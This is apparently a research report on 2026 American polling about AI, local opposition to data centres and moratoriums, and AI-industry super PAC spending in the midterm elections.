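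Each respondent also rated five problems, chosen at random from a list of 13. Data privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and online manipulation ranked near the top, and all four were in the news at the time. An AI failure that kills at least a tenth of humanity ranked below AI systems that unintentionally hurt people while doing their jobs. Zhang and Dafoe think respondents gave lower ratings to events they considered unlikely. Only 26% had much confidence in the federal government to manage AI, compared with 41% for technology companies in general.

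### Three series that repeat a question

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

Gallup's surveys with Bentley University show a different pattern, with attitudes improving for two years and then worsening. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

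YouGov has recorded a steeper change, with negative views of AI rising from 34% to just over 50% in three years, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (May 2026). The three series show different trends, but none suggests that Americans were clearly more comfortable with AI in 2026 than in 2023.

Fear of job losses has grown more consistently. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot (2026).

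Young people's views have changed the most. In 2018, 85% of Americans over 73 considered each problem in Zhang and Dafoe's survey very important, compared with 40% of those under 38. By 2026, 47% of adults under 30 told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. But in a YouGov (2026) poll at the start of June, 28% of adults under 45 thought AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18% of older adults.

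### The polls of autumn 2026

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that by the autumn even the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown, which President Trump resisted for fear of giving China an advantage. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

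Pew Research Center got almost the same result in February, when 63% said AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). So the events of the summer do not seem to have persuaded many people, though the comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure. Small changes also mean little, since YouGov's figure was over 70% in one poll in May and 65% in another at the end of the month.

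The gap between the parties may be growing. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures in September were 76% and 54%. The pollsters' different methods might explain some of this, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also showed a wide gap that month on a different question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considering the risks of AI very serious. Some Republicans may be adopting the president's view. If that continues, the majority for slowing down will come mainly from one party, and a divided Congress will find it easier to ignore.

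On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, about half of them very concerned and half somewhat concerned. 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

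In early October, the progressive polling project Navigator Research found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, while 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more. Respondents agreed much less about who should regulate AI. They could choose the three bodies they most trusted to do it, and 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies.

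### Wording and sponsors

Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while Gallup found that 39% thought it did more harm than good to society as a whole. The main reason for the gap is probably that Gallup offered a third answer, equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% chose. With that option available, only 9% thought AI did more good than harm, compared with 34% in the Quinnipiac poll.

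Support for stopping development depends just as much on how pollsters ask about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, found in October 2025 that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who support a pause would apparently accept a slowdown instead.

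In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% said they were concerned that AI could "potentially" threaten human survival, but somebody who puts the chance at 1% could truthfully say yes to that question. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

Campaign groups paid for many of the polls cited in political arguments. The consumer group Public Citizen collected dozens of polls in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) and concluded that voters "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Its own evidence doesn't support that. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, only 17% thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI. Most of the other questions were about caution or rules, which people can favour while still wanting the technology.

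A poll's sponsor seems to affect the size of the majority more than which side the majority takes. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that takes money from technology companies, found in February 2026 that only 21% of Americans supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons.

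### Where AI ranks among the country's problems

Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting answers. In July 2026 it asked 1,200 adults by telephone. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that "advancement of computers/technology", the category that would include AI, never rose above 1% from January to September. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living. Some people worried about AI may have answered "jobs" instead, but unemployment was also at 1%. By comparison, 64% of Americans named nuclear war in 1959.

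AI does better when people choose from a list. Navigator asks respondents to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on:

| Issue | Share choosing it in their top five |
|---|---|
| AI, December 2025 | 7% |
| AI, August 2026 | 11% |
| AI, September 2026 | 16% |
| AI, October 2026 | 21% |
| Inflation and the cost of living, October 2026 | 61% |
| Jobs and the economy, October 2026 | 44% |
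| Healthcare, October 2026 | 41% |

By October AI was level with crime and taxes. No other issue on the list grew as much in 2026, which is the best evidence that AI is becoming more salient. But a person can rank AI fifth on such a list and still not consider it when voting.

Despite the increase, AI was still not a top priority for voters by the November election. On 29 October, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities. Senior congressional staff had expected something similar. In April, 93% of those surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought inflation would be among the three most important issues for voters, and 6% said the same of AI and data centres. More of them might have chosen AI by October, but few had reason to tell their bosses that the issue would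 lose them their seats.

Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In July Pew Research Center found that 51% agreed with neither party's policies on AI. In a spring survey of 1,330 adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn't done enough to regulate AI*. Matt Levendusky, a professor at the university, said this offered "real potential rewards to either party". Australia's main parties had competed for similar rewards when they sought to set a minimum age for social media, but the public there agreed on a particular law.

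### Rising use

People have kept adopting AI while worrying about it. YouGov reported that ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users worldwide in March 2025 and 810 million that November. In a February 2026 YouGov poll, 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly, yet 58% had little or no trust in it. The Next Web (2026) reported a Pew finding that 21% of American workers used AI in their jobs, up from 16% in 2024. About half of adults did not use chatbots at all, but most of them cited lack of interest, so this was not mainly a boycott.

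People who use AI often are more hopeful about it than others, but most still want more regulation. Navigator found that 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI, compared with 11% of people who seldom or never used it, and that 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation.

Rising use of AI makes it unlikely that customers will restrict AI companies the way European supermarkets restricted GM crops, because people who give up a chatbot lose something they find useful. Growing dependence could also weaken support for strict laws.

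### Safety at a price

Polls test opinion better when their questions mention a drawback. In September 2025 Gallup conducted a poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American competition with China. In that poll, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and 80% still wanted the government to maintain such rules when the question added that AI might develop more slowly as a result. In a Quinnipiac poll a year later, 91% called guardrails important and 86% supported independent standards even if they slowed development. Mentioning a possible delay may therefore reduce support by between 5 and 17 points, though the questions in each pair also differed in other ways.

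Losing to China is a more frightening prospect than delay. In July 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked voters to choose between a careful approach and moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question described this approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people could have chosen it for national security reasons.

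The AP-NORC poll avoided that problem. About eight in ten adults considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so the results don't show what they would give up for either. A pollster could measure how many people the China argument would persuade by presenting it to a random half of the sample and comparing the two halves. Even that would be a mild test compared with the advertising that helped defeat food labelling in California.

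A larger experiment did make people choose between safety and innovation. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) showed pairs of invented regulations to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time. The other two features affected people's choices about a quarter as much.

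A 12-point lead is much smaller than the majorities in ordinary polls. This is partly because respondents were weighing three features at once, but the small lead also suggests that many people who support safety want innovation nearly as much. The preference for safety was weaker among people with high incomes, good educations and professional or managerial jobs. If Gilens and Page are right that affluent people have more influence on policy, AI policy will probably be less cautious than the public as a whole would like.

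### Europe and China

Britons, Germans and Americans had the strongest preference for safety in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but so slightly that it could have been chance. China was still among the countries with the strongest support for regulating AI in general. Respondents in all four countries preferred governments to companies as the regulator.

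Germans and Britons favoured international rules on AI, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. An agreement to slow down AI would depend mainly on the United States and China, so it would need the support of two publics with little enthusiasm for international regulation.

People in many other countries are also more optimistic than Americans. In 2025, 59% of people around the world expected AI to do more good than harm, up from 55% a year earlier, according to Stanford figures cited by Axios. Judging by the German surveys that Kieslich and Lünich cited, concern about AI may influence Europeans' votes no more than it influences Americans' votes.

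### Different worries, different laws

A majority for "more regulation" combines people who want quite different things.

| Worry | Poll result | Laws it might support |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 79% expect fewer jobs within ten years (Gallup) | Retraining, better unemployment pay, limits on replacing workers |
| Children | 85% of voters are concerned about the effect of chatbots on children and teenagers (Public Citizen) | Age checks, warnings, parental controls |
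| Misuse | 52% worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Security rules, criminal penalties |
| Loss of control | 73% are concerned about a threat to human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Safety tests, licences, limits on training |
| Bills and local sites | 49% oppose new data centres in their area and 21% support them (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | Refused permits, separate electricity rates |

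The figure on children comes from a May 2025 poll for Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology. Of these worries, loss of control gives the clearest reason to restrict the training of frontier models. Politicians could pass popular laws on chatbots for teenagers and retraining for workers without restricting the laboratories' research. Such laws may well satisfy parents. In a February 2026 poll published by the National Parents Union, 84% wanted parental controls over chatbots and 86% wanted the law to require warnings before chatbots showed minors violent material.

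It is harder to tell how many people put loss of control first. When Navigator asked people for their two greatest concerns, 44% chose safety and security, while 35% chose the economy and 35% the effect on society. But the safety option combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so someone worried only about scams would have chosen it too. Support for one strict rule is clearer. In January 2025, 73% of Americans told the AI Policy Institute that companies should need a government board's approval before releasing advanced models, with no difference between the parties.

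People also tend to oppose preemption when pollsters explain it. In a November 2025 YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, 57% opposed using a military spending bill to stop states from regulating AI, while 19% supported it. Even Trump voters opposed it, by 43% to 25%. Nearly a quarter of all respondents took neither side, which is common for questions about legislative procedure.

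People can act on their worries about local data centres without persuading Congress, which is unusual among concerns about AI. Annenberg's respondents were more likely to expect AI to harm household utility costs than to help them, and neighbours who disagree about other AI issues can still oppose the same data centre.

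## Local opposition to data centres, 2024 to 2026

Training an AI model requires no permit, but the data centre used for it usually needs several. American towns and counties have refused or suspended hundreds of these permits, and on 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Opposition to data centres has produced more binding limits than any other kind of hostility to AI. But most of these limits apply to a single town or county, and companies are still building far more than opponents have stopped.

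### Why developers need local consent

A data centre is a building full of servers, the computers that store data and run AI models. The largest can use as much electricity as a city. A developer typically has to ask a town or county to rezone the land, ask a utility for a grid connection, and find water for cooling. Local authorities make most permitting decisions, so even a supportive White House has limited control over delays, according to *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from Data Center Watch, a group that tracks disputes over data centres.

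Data centre developers are in much the same position as the utilities that wanted to build reactors. Opponents only have to persuade a council to withhold something the project needs, and councillors can lose their seats over one project. In June 2023 voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project the next month. In November 2024 voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had backed a site for Amazon.

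It can be hard to tell from outside whether a data centre trains AI models, but this hasn't deterred opponents, because they object to large data centres whatever they are used for.

Data Center Watch had identified 142 opposition groups in March 2025. A year later it had identified 833, in every state but one (Rogelberg, *Data center hate is snowballing*, 2026). By then, developers had moved beyond established areas such as Northern Virginia into rural counties, where people had little experience of such projects. A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area (Xinhua, *Data center backlash tests U.S. AI expansion*, 2026). Politicians from both parties have joined the opposition, with Republicans complaining more about tax breaks and Democrats more about the environment.

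### What the trackers count

Newspapers quote Data Center Watch's totals most often. Its 2025 figures are in Fortune (2026), its first-quarter 2026 figures are in its own *Q1 2026*, and its spring figures are in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
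| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

These headline figures combine blocked and delayed projects. Data Center Watch calls a project *blocked* if officials refuse it a permit or the developer withdraws it because of opposition, and *delayed* if opposition has upset the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. In its first report, which covered about two years to March 2025, it counted $18 billion of blocked projects and another $46 billion of delayed ones. If delays still make up most of the total, the 2026 figures consist mainly of data centres that may still open.

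One large project can also distort the totals. Of the $18 billion in the first report, $14 billion was one development near Phoenix, Arizona, which the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024. Three months later Tract announced a similar project nearby, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project, so the original stayed on the list as blocked.

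The tracker, Data Center Watch, belongs to 10a Labs, a company that does research for AI firms. It sells detailed versions of its reports, which gives it some interest in making political risk look large. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, notes that language models and human analysts produced the first report. Data Center Watch acknowledges that blaming delays on opposition alone oversimplifies them, since developers also run into trouble with utilities, regulators and the market.

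Other counts are hard to reconcile with these figures. Egan, writing for the market research company Industrial Info Resources, reports 112 cancelled or delayed projects that were due to start construction between 2025 and 2027. That is more projects than Data Center Watch counted in early 2026, but their combined value is only about $58 billion.

Cancellations are a better measure because a cancelled project has stopped, at least for now. In 2023, developers cancelled two data centres because of local opposition, followed by six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to a count by the news site Heatmap cited in Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Fortune reports more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026.

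*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Relae, a climate company, found 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Relae valued the cancelled projects at $64 billion. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), local governments refused seven of the projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Because these counts come from different organisations, they don't show whether cancellations slowed between the winter and the summer.

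### Moratoriums in towns and states

Local governments adopted eight data centre moratoriums in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026, according to a survey cited in the Axios report *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). Seattle's council approved a one-year halt in June 2026, and voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, banned data centres altogether.

Many places restricted data centres before anyone had proposed one there, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion site in a neighbouring town across the state line. Independence County, Arkansas, halted data centres until 2031 because of its limited water supply, although it had no specific project to consider.

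These early halts block little construction at first. But they may last longer than a ban on an established industry, because they take effect before anyone in the county depends on data centres for wages or taxes. New York and France banned fracking under similar conditions, and both bans remain in force.

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium. In April 2026 its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new data centres using more than 20 megawatts. (A large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts.) Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because legislators would not exempt a project in Jay, a town that had lost its paper mill and hoped for new jobs. Legislators failed to override the veto. Maine did end its tax incentives for data centres, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

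New York's legislature passed its own moratorium, but Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill needed more work. On 14 July she signed an executive order instead, halting state permits for new data centres above 50 megawatts for up to a year while regulators write rules on power, water and pollution. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) notes that Hochul was seeking re-election and that Democrats wanted to show voters they were dealing with high utility bills.

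Large electricity users, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in New York totalling more than 12 gigawatts. Yet the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Davis and Olson cite, estimates that the order has delayed only about one gigawatt. New York had not attracted the biggest data centres. Texas has many more, and its governor, Greg Abbott, has ordered an audit that is adding months to projects waiting for a grid connection.

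### What the November measures did

The 40 results against data centres included outright bans and some votes with no legal force. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) describes each type.

| What voters did on 3 November 2026 | Contests |
|---|---|
| Banned all data centres | 5 |
| Banned large data centres, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 |
| Adopted a six-month moratorium | 3 |
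| Refused to rezone land or allow data centres on it | 5 |
| Introduced zoning rules where there were none | 2 |
| Required a public vote on certain large projects | 2 |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 |
| Rejected a village's terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 |
| Gave a non-binding opinion against data centres | 9 |

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a requirement for extra review of some developments, including data centres. So 31 of the 41 contests produced a legally binding limit, and 17 of those limits were bans. Ohio held more than half of the contests. Conneaut, Defiance and several other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

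*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the contests chose the side opposed to data centres. These places are not a random sample, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, which people organise where they are already angry. But a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so the towns that voted may not have been very unusual.

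Some proposals never reached the ballot. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. A judge in Missouri ruled that residents of Independence could not hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data centre, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The council in Mason, Michigan, repealed its data centre rules rather than let residents vote on them, which left it free to pass new ones.

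### How much of the expansion has opposition stopped?

At the end of October, Davis and Olson counted 539 planned data centres in the continental United States and 181 under construction. SemiAnalysis expected the industry to add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and nearly half of that was already at an advanced stage.

Comparing cancellations with that expansion assumes that the trackers and the map count the same sorts of project. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reports that the 25 cancellations in 2025 removed at least 4.7 gigawatts of capacity, or about 188 megawatts each. If the projects cancelled in 2026 were as big on average, the 16 cancellations in the third quarter removed about 3 gigawatts.

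| Stopped or disrupted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 16 sites cancelled, July to September | 539 planned sites | 3% |
| 16 sites cancelled, July to September | 181 sites under construction | 9% |
| 120 sites blocked or delayed, January to June | 539 planned sites | 22% |
| 120 sites blocked or delayed, January to June | 181 sites under construction | 66% |
| 3 gigawatts cancelled, July to September | 50 gigawatts expected in 2027 | 6% |

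Planned sites are the fairest baseline for cancellations, since opponents usually stop a project before construction begins. If cancellations continued at the third quarter's rate for a year, developers would lose 64 sites, or about 12% of those now planned. The 22% figure is much less informative because many of the delayed projects will open eventually, and some may appear in both quarters' totals.

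The capacity estimate could be too high or too low. An earlier blocked project in Virginia would have cost $500 million for 50 megawatts. At that price, Relae's $64 billion would have bought 6.4 gigawatts. But companies often include chips in the announced value of an AI project. OpenAI's Stargate programme, for example, began with a plan to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts. At that price, $64 billion would have bought only 1.3 gigawatts. The third quarter's cancellations therefore represent between 3% and 13% of the capacity expected in 2027, although the cancelled sites would have opened over several years.

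According to Data Center Watch, the projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter amounted to more than half of the large developments it began tracking in that period. The true share is probably lower, because the group searches local news and petitions for disputes and so finds controversial projects more easily than uncontroversial ones.

Local opposition has probably had little effect so far on the computing power available to AI companies. It could matter more towards the end of the decade, because most of the data centres that towns are refusing now would have opened after 2027. Frontier research might be among the last things affected, because a company short of capacity could raise prices or limit customers' use before it cut back on training its next model.

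### Moving to another site

Data centres that train AI models can be a long way from their users, whereas gas companies have to drill where the gas is. A data centre developer refused by one county can therefore try another, as Tract did in Arizona. Other developers stay and scale down their plans. In Virginia, DC Blox withdrew its plan for a $500 million data centre near Richmond, then proposed a building about a third of the size on part of the same property that needed no rezoning. The backers of the Stratos project in Utah also made it smaller after objections about water, power and governance.

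Moving a project to another site still takes time, and places willing to accept one may be getting scarcer. A developer may spend months negotiating for land and a grid connection before residents hear a rumour of the project and organise against it. Developers who move abroad might also face opposition, since Data Center Watch now tracks similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. They would also need a country with spare electricity and a government they trusted with their most valuable computers.

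### Power shortages

Many data centres would be late even without local opposition. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2026 that only 50 to 60% of the capacity planned for the next year or two might open on time. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites an analytics firm's estimate that perhaps half of the projects due to start operating in 2026 would be late. Denning gives trouble getting electricity as a big reason and local resistance as another.

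SemiAnalysis disputes the claim that half of the capacity due in 2026 was late or cancelled. It agrees that some sites have serious problems, and reports that one meant for Oracle has been delayed to 2029. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that another firm, Sightline, was tracking only nine cancelled projects in February 2026, but found that more than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 had been late.

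Opposition and power shortages also make each other worse. A developer that can't get enough electricity from the grid may build its own gas-fired power station, which gives residents something else to oppose. If they delay the project, the developer may need a new agreement with the utility. Project Jupiter, a $165 billion development in New Mexico, has faced local opposition, permit problems and doubts about its power supply at the same time. As with reactors in the 1970s, there may be no correct way to divide the delay among the causes.

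Some executives have begun to worry more about opposition from neighbours than about power supply, according to The Information. They may be right, since a company can get turbines by paying enough but can't always persuade a county board that way.

### Pledges, payments and lawsuits

In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and said it would stop asking towns for property tax reductions. OpenAI announced "community plans" for its Stargate sites that month and promised to cover its own energy costs. Anthropic made a similar promise in February, and in March several large technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to protect other customers from higher bills.

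Residents can't easily check whether such promises protect them. A company can pay for the power lines to its site, but its demand may still raise everyone's electricity prices. Studies cited by Rogelberg estimate that data centres will increase wholesale electricity prices by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Anthropic said it would also try to estimate and cover such increases. This goes further than paying for equipment, but it depends on the company's own estimate.

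The pledges also have not defused the opposition so far. Most local moratoriums and all the November votes came after them. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary programmes reduced people's demand for regulation, but their experiments did not ask people to accept a large industrial building nearby. Without the pledges, the votes might have gone even further against the industry, though at 77% there was little room for that.

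Developers have had more success with lawsuits and direct payments. Saline Township, a farming community in Michigan, rejected a $16 billion data centre in 2025. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled, receiving about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes, and construction soon began. A small township can't easily afford years in court against such a large company. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers elsewhere are also suing and have won some cases.

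### Overriding local bans

States can usually override their towns, as Texas did when it cancelled Denton's fracking ban. West Virginia did this for data centres in April 2025, before most of the local campaigns began. Its law stops counties and towns from applying their own zoning and noise rules to large data centres that the state has certified.

Other states may now find it harder to copy West Virginia. Texas had thousands of oil and gas workers and royalty owners to support its law, whereas a finished data centre employs relatively few people. Legislators have also seen how their own voters feel about data centres. Arizona moved in June to suspend a sales tax exemption for data centres for three years, and the newly elected governors of Georgia and Maine have called for statewide pauses (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

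President Trump said that communities resisting data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*). But his December 2025 order calling for a federal law to preempt state AI rules excluded state rules on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The administration has concentrated on what the federal government already controls, such as by offering federal land for data centres. The federal energy regulator is also considering new rules for connecting users of more than about 20 megawatts to the grid. Faster connections would help developers, but they would still need to find sites.

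### Electricity bills or AI?

Most of the evidence suggests that people oppose data centres mainly for local reasons. In its first report, Data Center Watch found that the common complaints were higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. A survey it cited found that most Americans supported building data centres in general but were sceptical about having one nearby. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida before the November election, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door.

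The measures themselves also seem to target data centres' use of land, power and water rather than AI. Bonatesta reports that developers in Grove City, Ohio, must now win a public vote for any project that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The rule covers a huge data centre for streaming films, and it exempts a small one even if it runs a dangerous AI model. This is weaker evidence of what voters think, because towns have clear powers over land use but no obvious power to regulate AI models, so people who feared AI might have written the same rules.

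Dislike of AI has probably become more important to the opposition since 2025. Denning lists the threat to jobs among the reasons for opposing data centres, alongside bills, land and water. A Heatmap poll in June 2026 found that AI infrastructure was least popular among Democrats and young people. Young people's view of AI has also worsened more than any other group's. Huq (2026), in *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local*, notes that the opposition reflects worries about water, power and noise but comes when most of the public distrusts AI.

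If people oppose data centres mainly because of electricity bills and noise, developers can pay more for power, build farther from houses and share more of the tax revenue. The opposition would then make AI somewhat more expensive without stopping it. People who fear for their jobs or safety have less reason to accept these concessions, but a local ban does little to protect them, since a model trained in the next state can affect them just as much.

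New York's halt is due to end by July 2027, and regulators are supposed to have written rules on power and water by then. If opposition there fades once developers have to pay their full costs, electricity bills were probably the main objection.

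## The AI industry's campaigns and the 2026 midterm elections

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, but there is little sign that this made the public less hostile to AI. Many of their advertisements barely mentioned AI, and in November the candidates they supported lost most of the close races. It is less clear that voters were punishing the industry, because Democrats won across the country for many other reasons, and some of the losing candidates also had support from a network that wants stricter rules on AI.

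### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count by the technology writer Molly White cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

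The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million.

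Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. In February Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to a related nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, though a gift like that can free other donations for campaigning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave Public First $1 million.

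Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

### Advertisements about something else

Before the Texas primary in March, Leading the Future's Republican arm, American Mission, spent about $372,000 on a television advertisement that called the Republican candidate Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement mentioned his support for investing in technology to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI. Gober won the nomination.

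In New York, the network attacked Alex Bores, a Democrat who had co-written a state AI safety law, over his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir.

The food industry's campaign against Proposition 37 also avoided defending its product, but it had to defeat only one measure. An advertisement about immigration may help elect a legislator friendly to the AI industry, but it gives viewers no reason to think better of AI.

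### New York's 12th District

Bores was running in the June Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Sataua puts Public First's spending for him at about $15 million. An account published by Encode, a group that favours regulating AI, puts it at roughly $12 million, out of more than $18 million from several super PACs. The race drew over $40 million of outside money in total and was the most expensive House primary of the year.

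Bores came a close second among five candidates. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future therefore kept a prominent critic out of Congress, but the seat went to someone with similar views on AI safety.

It is unclear whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat. The $8 million of attack ads could have decided such a close race, but his supporters spent about twice as much. Lasher had also once worked for the district's retiring congressman, which probably helped him with local Democrats. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who thought it remarkable that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result: "I think they know they were not responsible for it."

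The spending may have mattered more to politicians elsewhere. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring millions of dollars in attacks, and that a rival network may pay to answer them. Bores told Sledge that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In Utah, the White House had pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He campaigned against AI super PACs and won his state senate race in June.

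### "Data Center Darline"

AI money became an issue in the South Carolina campaign. American Mission and a super PAC that promotes data centres spent about $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, more than AI groups spent on any other close race in November. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that advertisements portrayed Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about data centres than about the cost of living.

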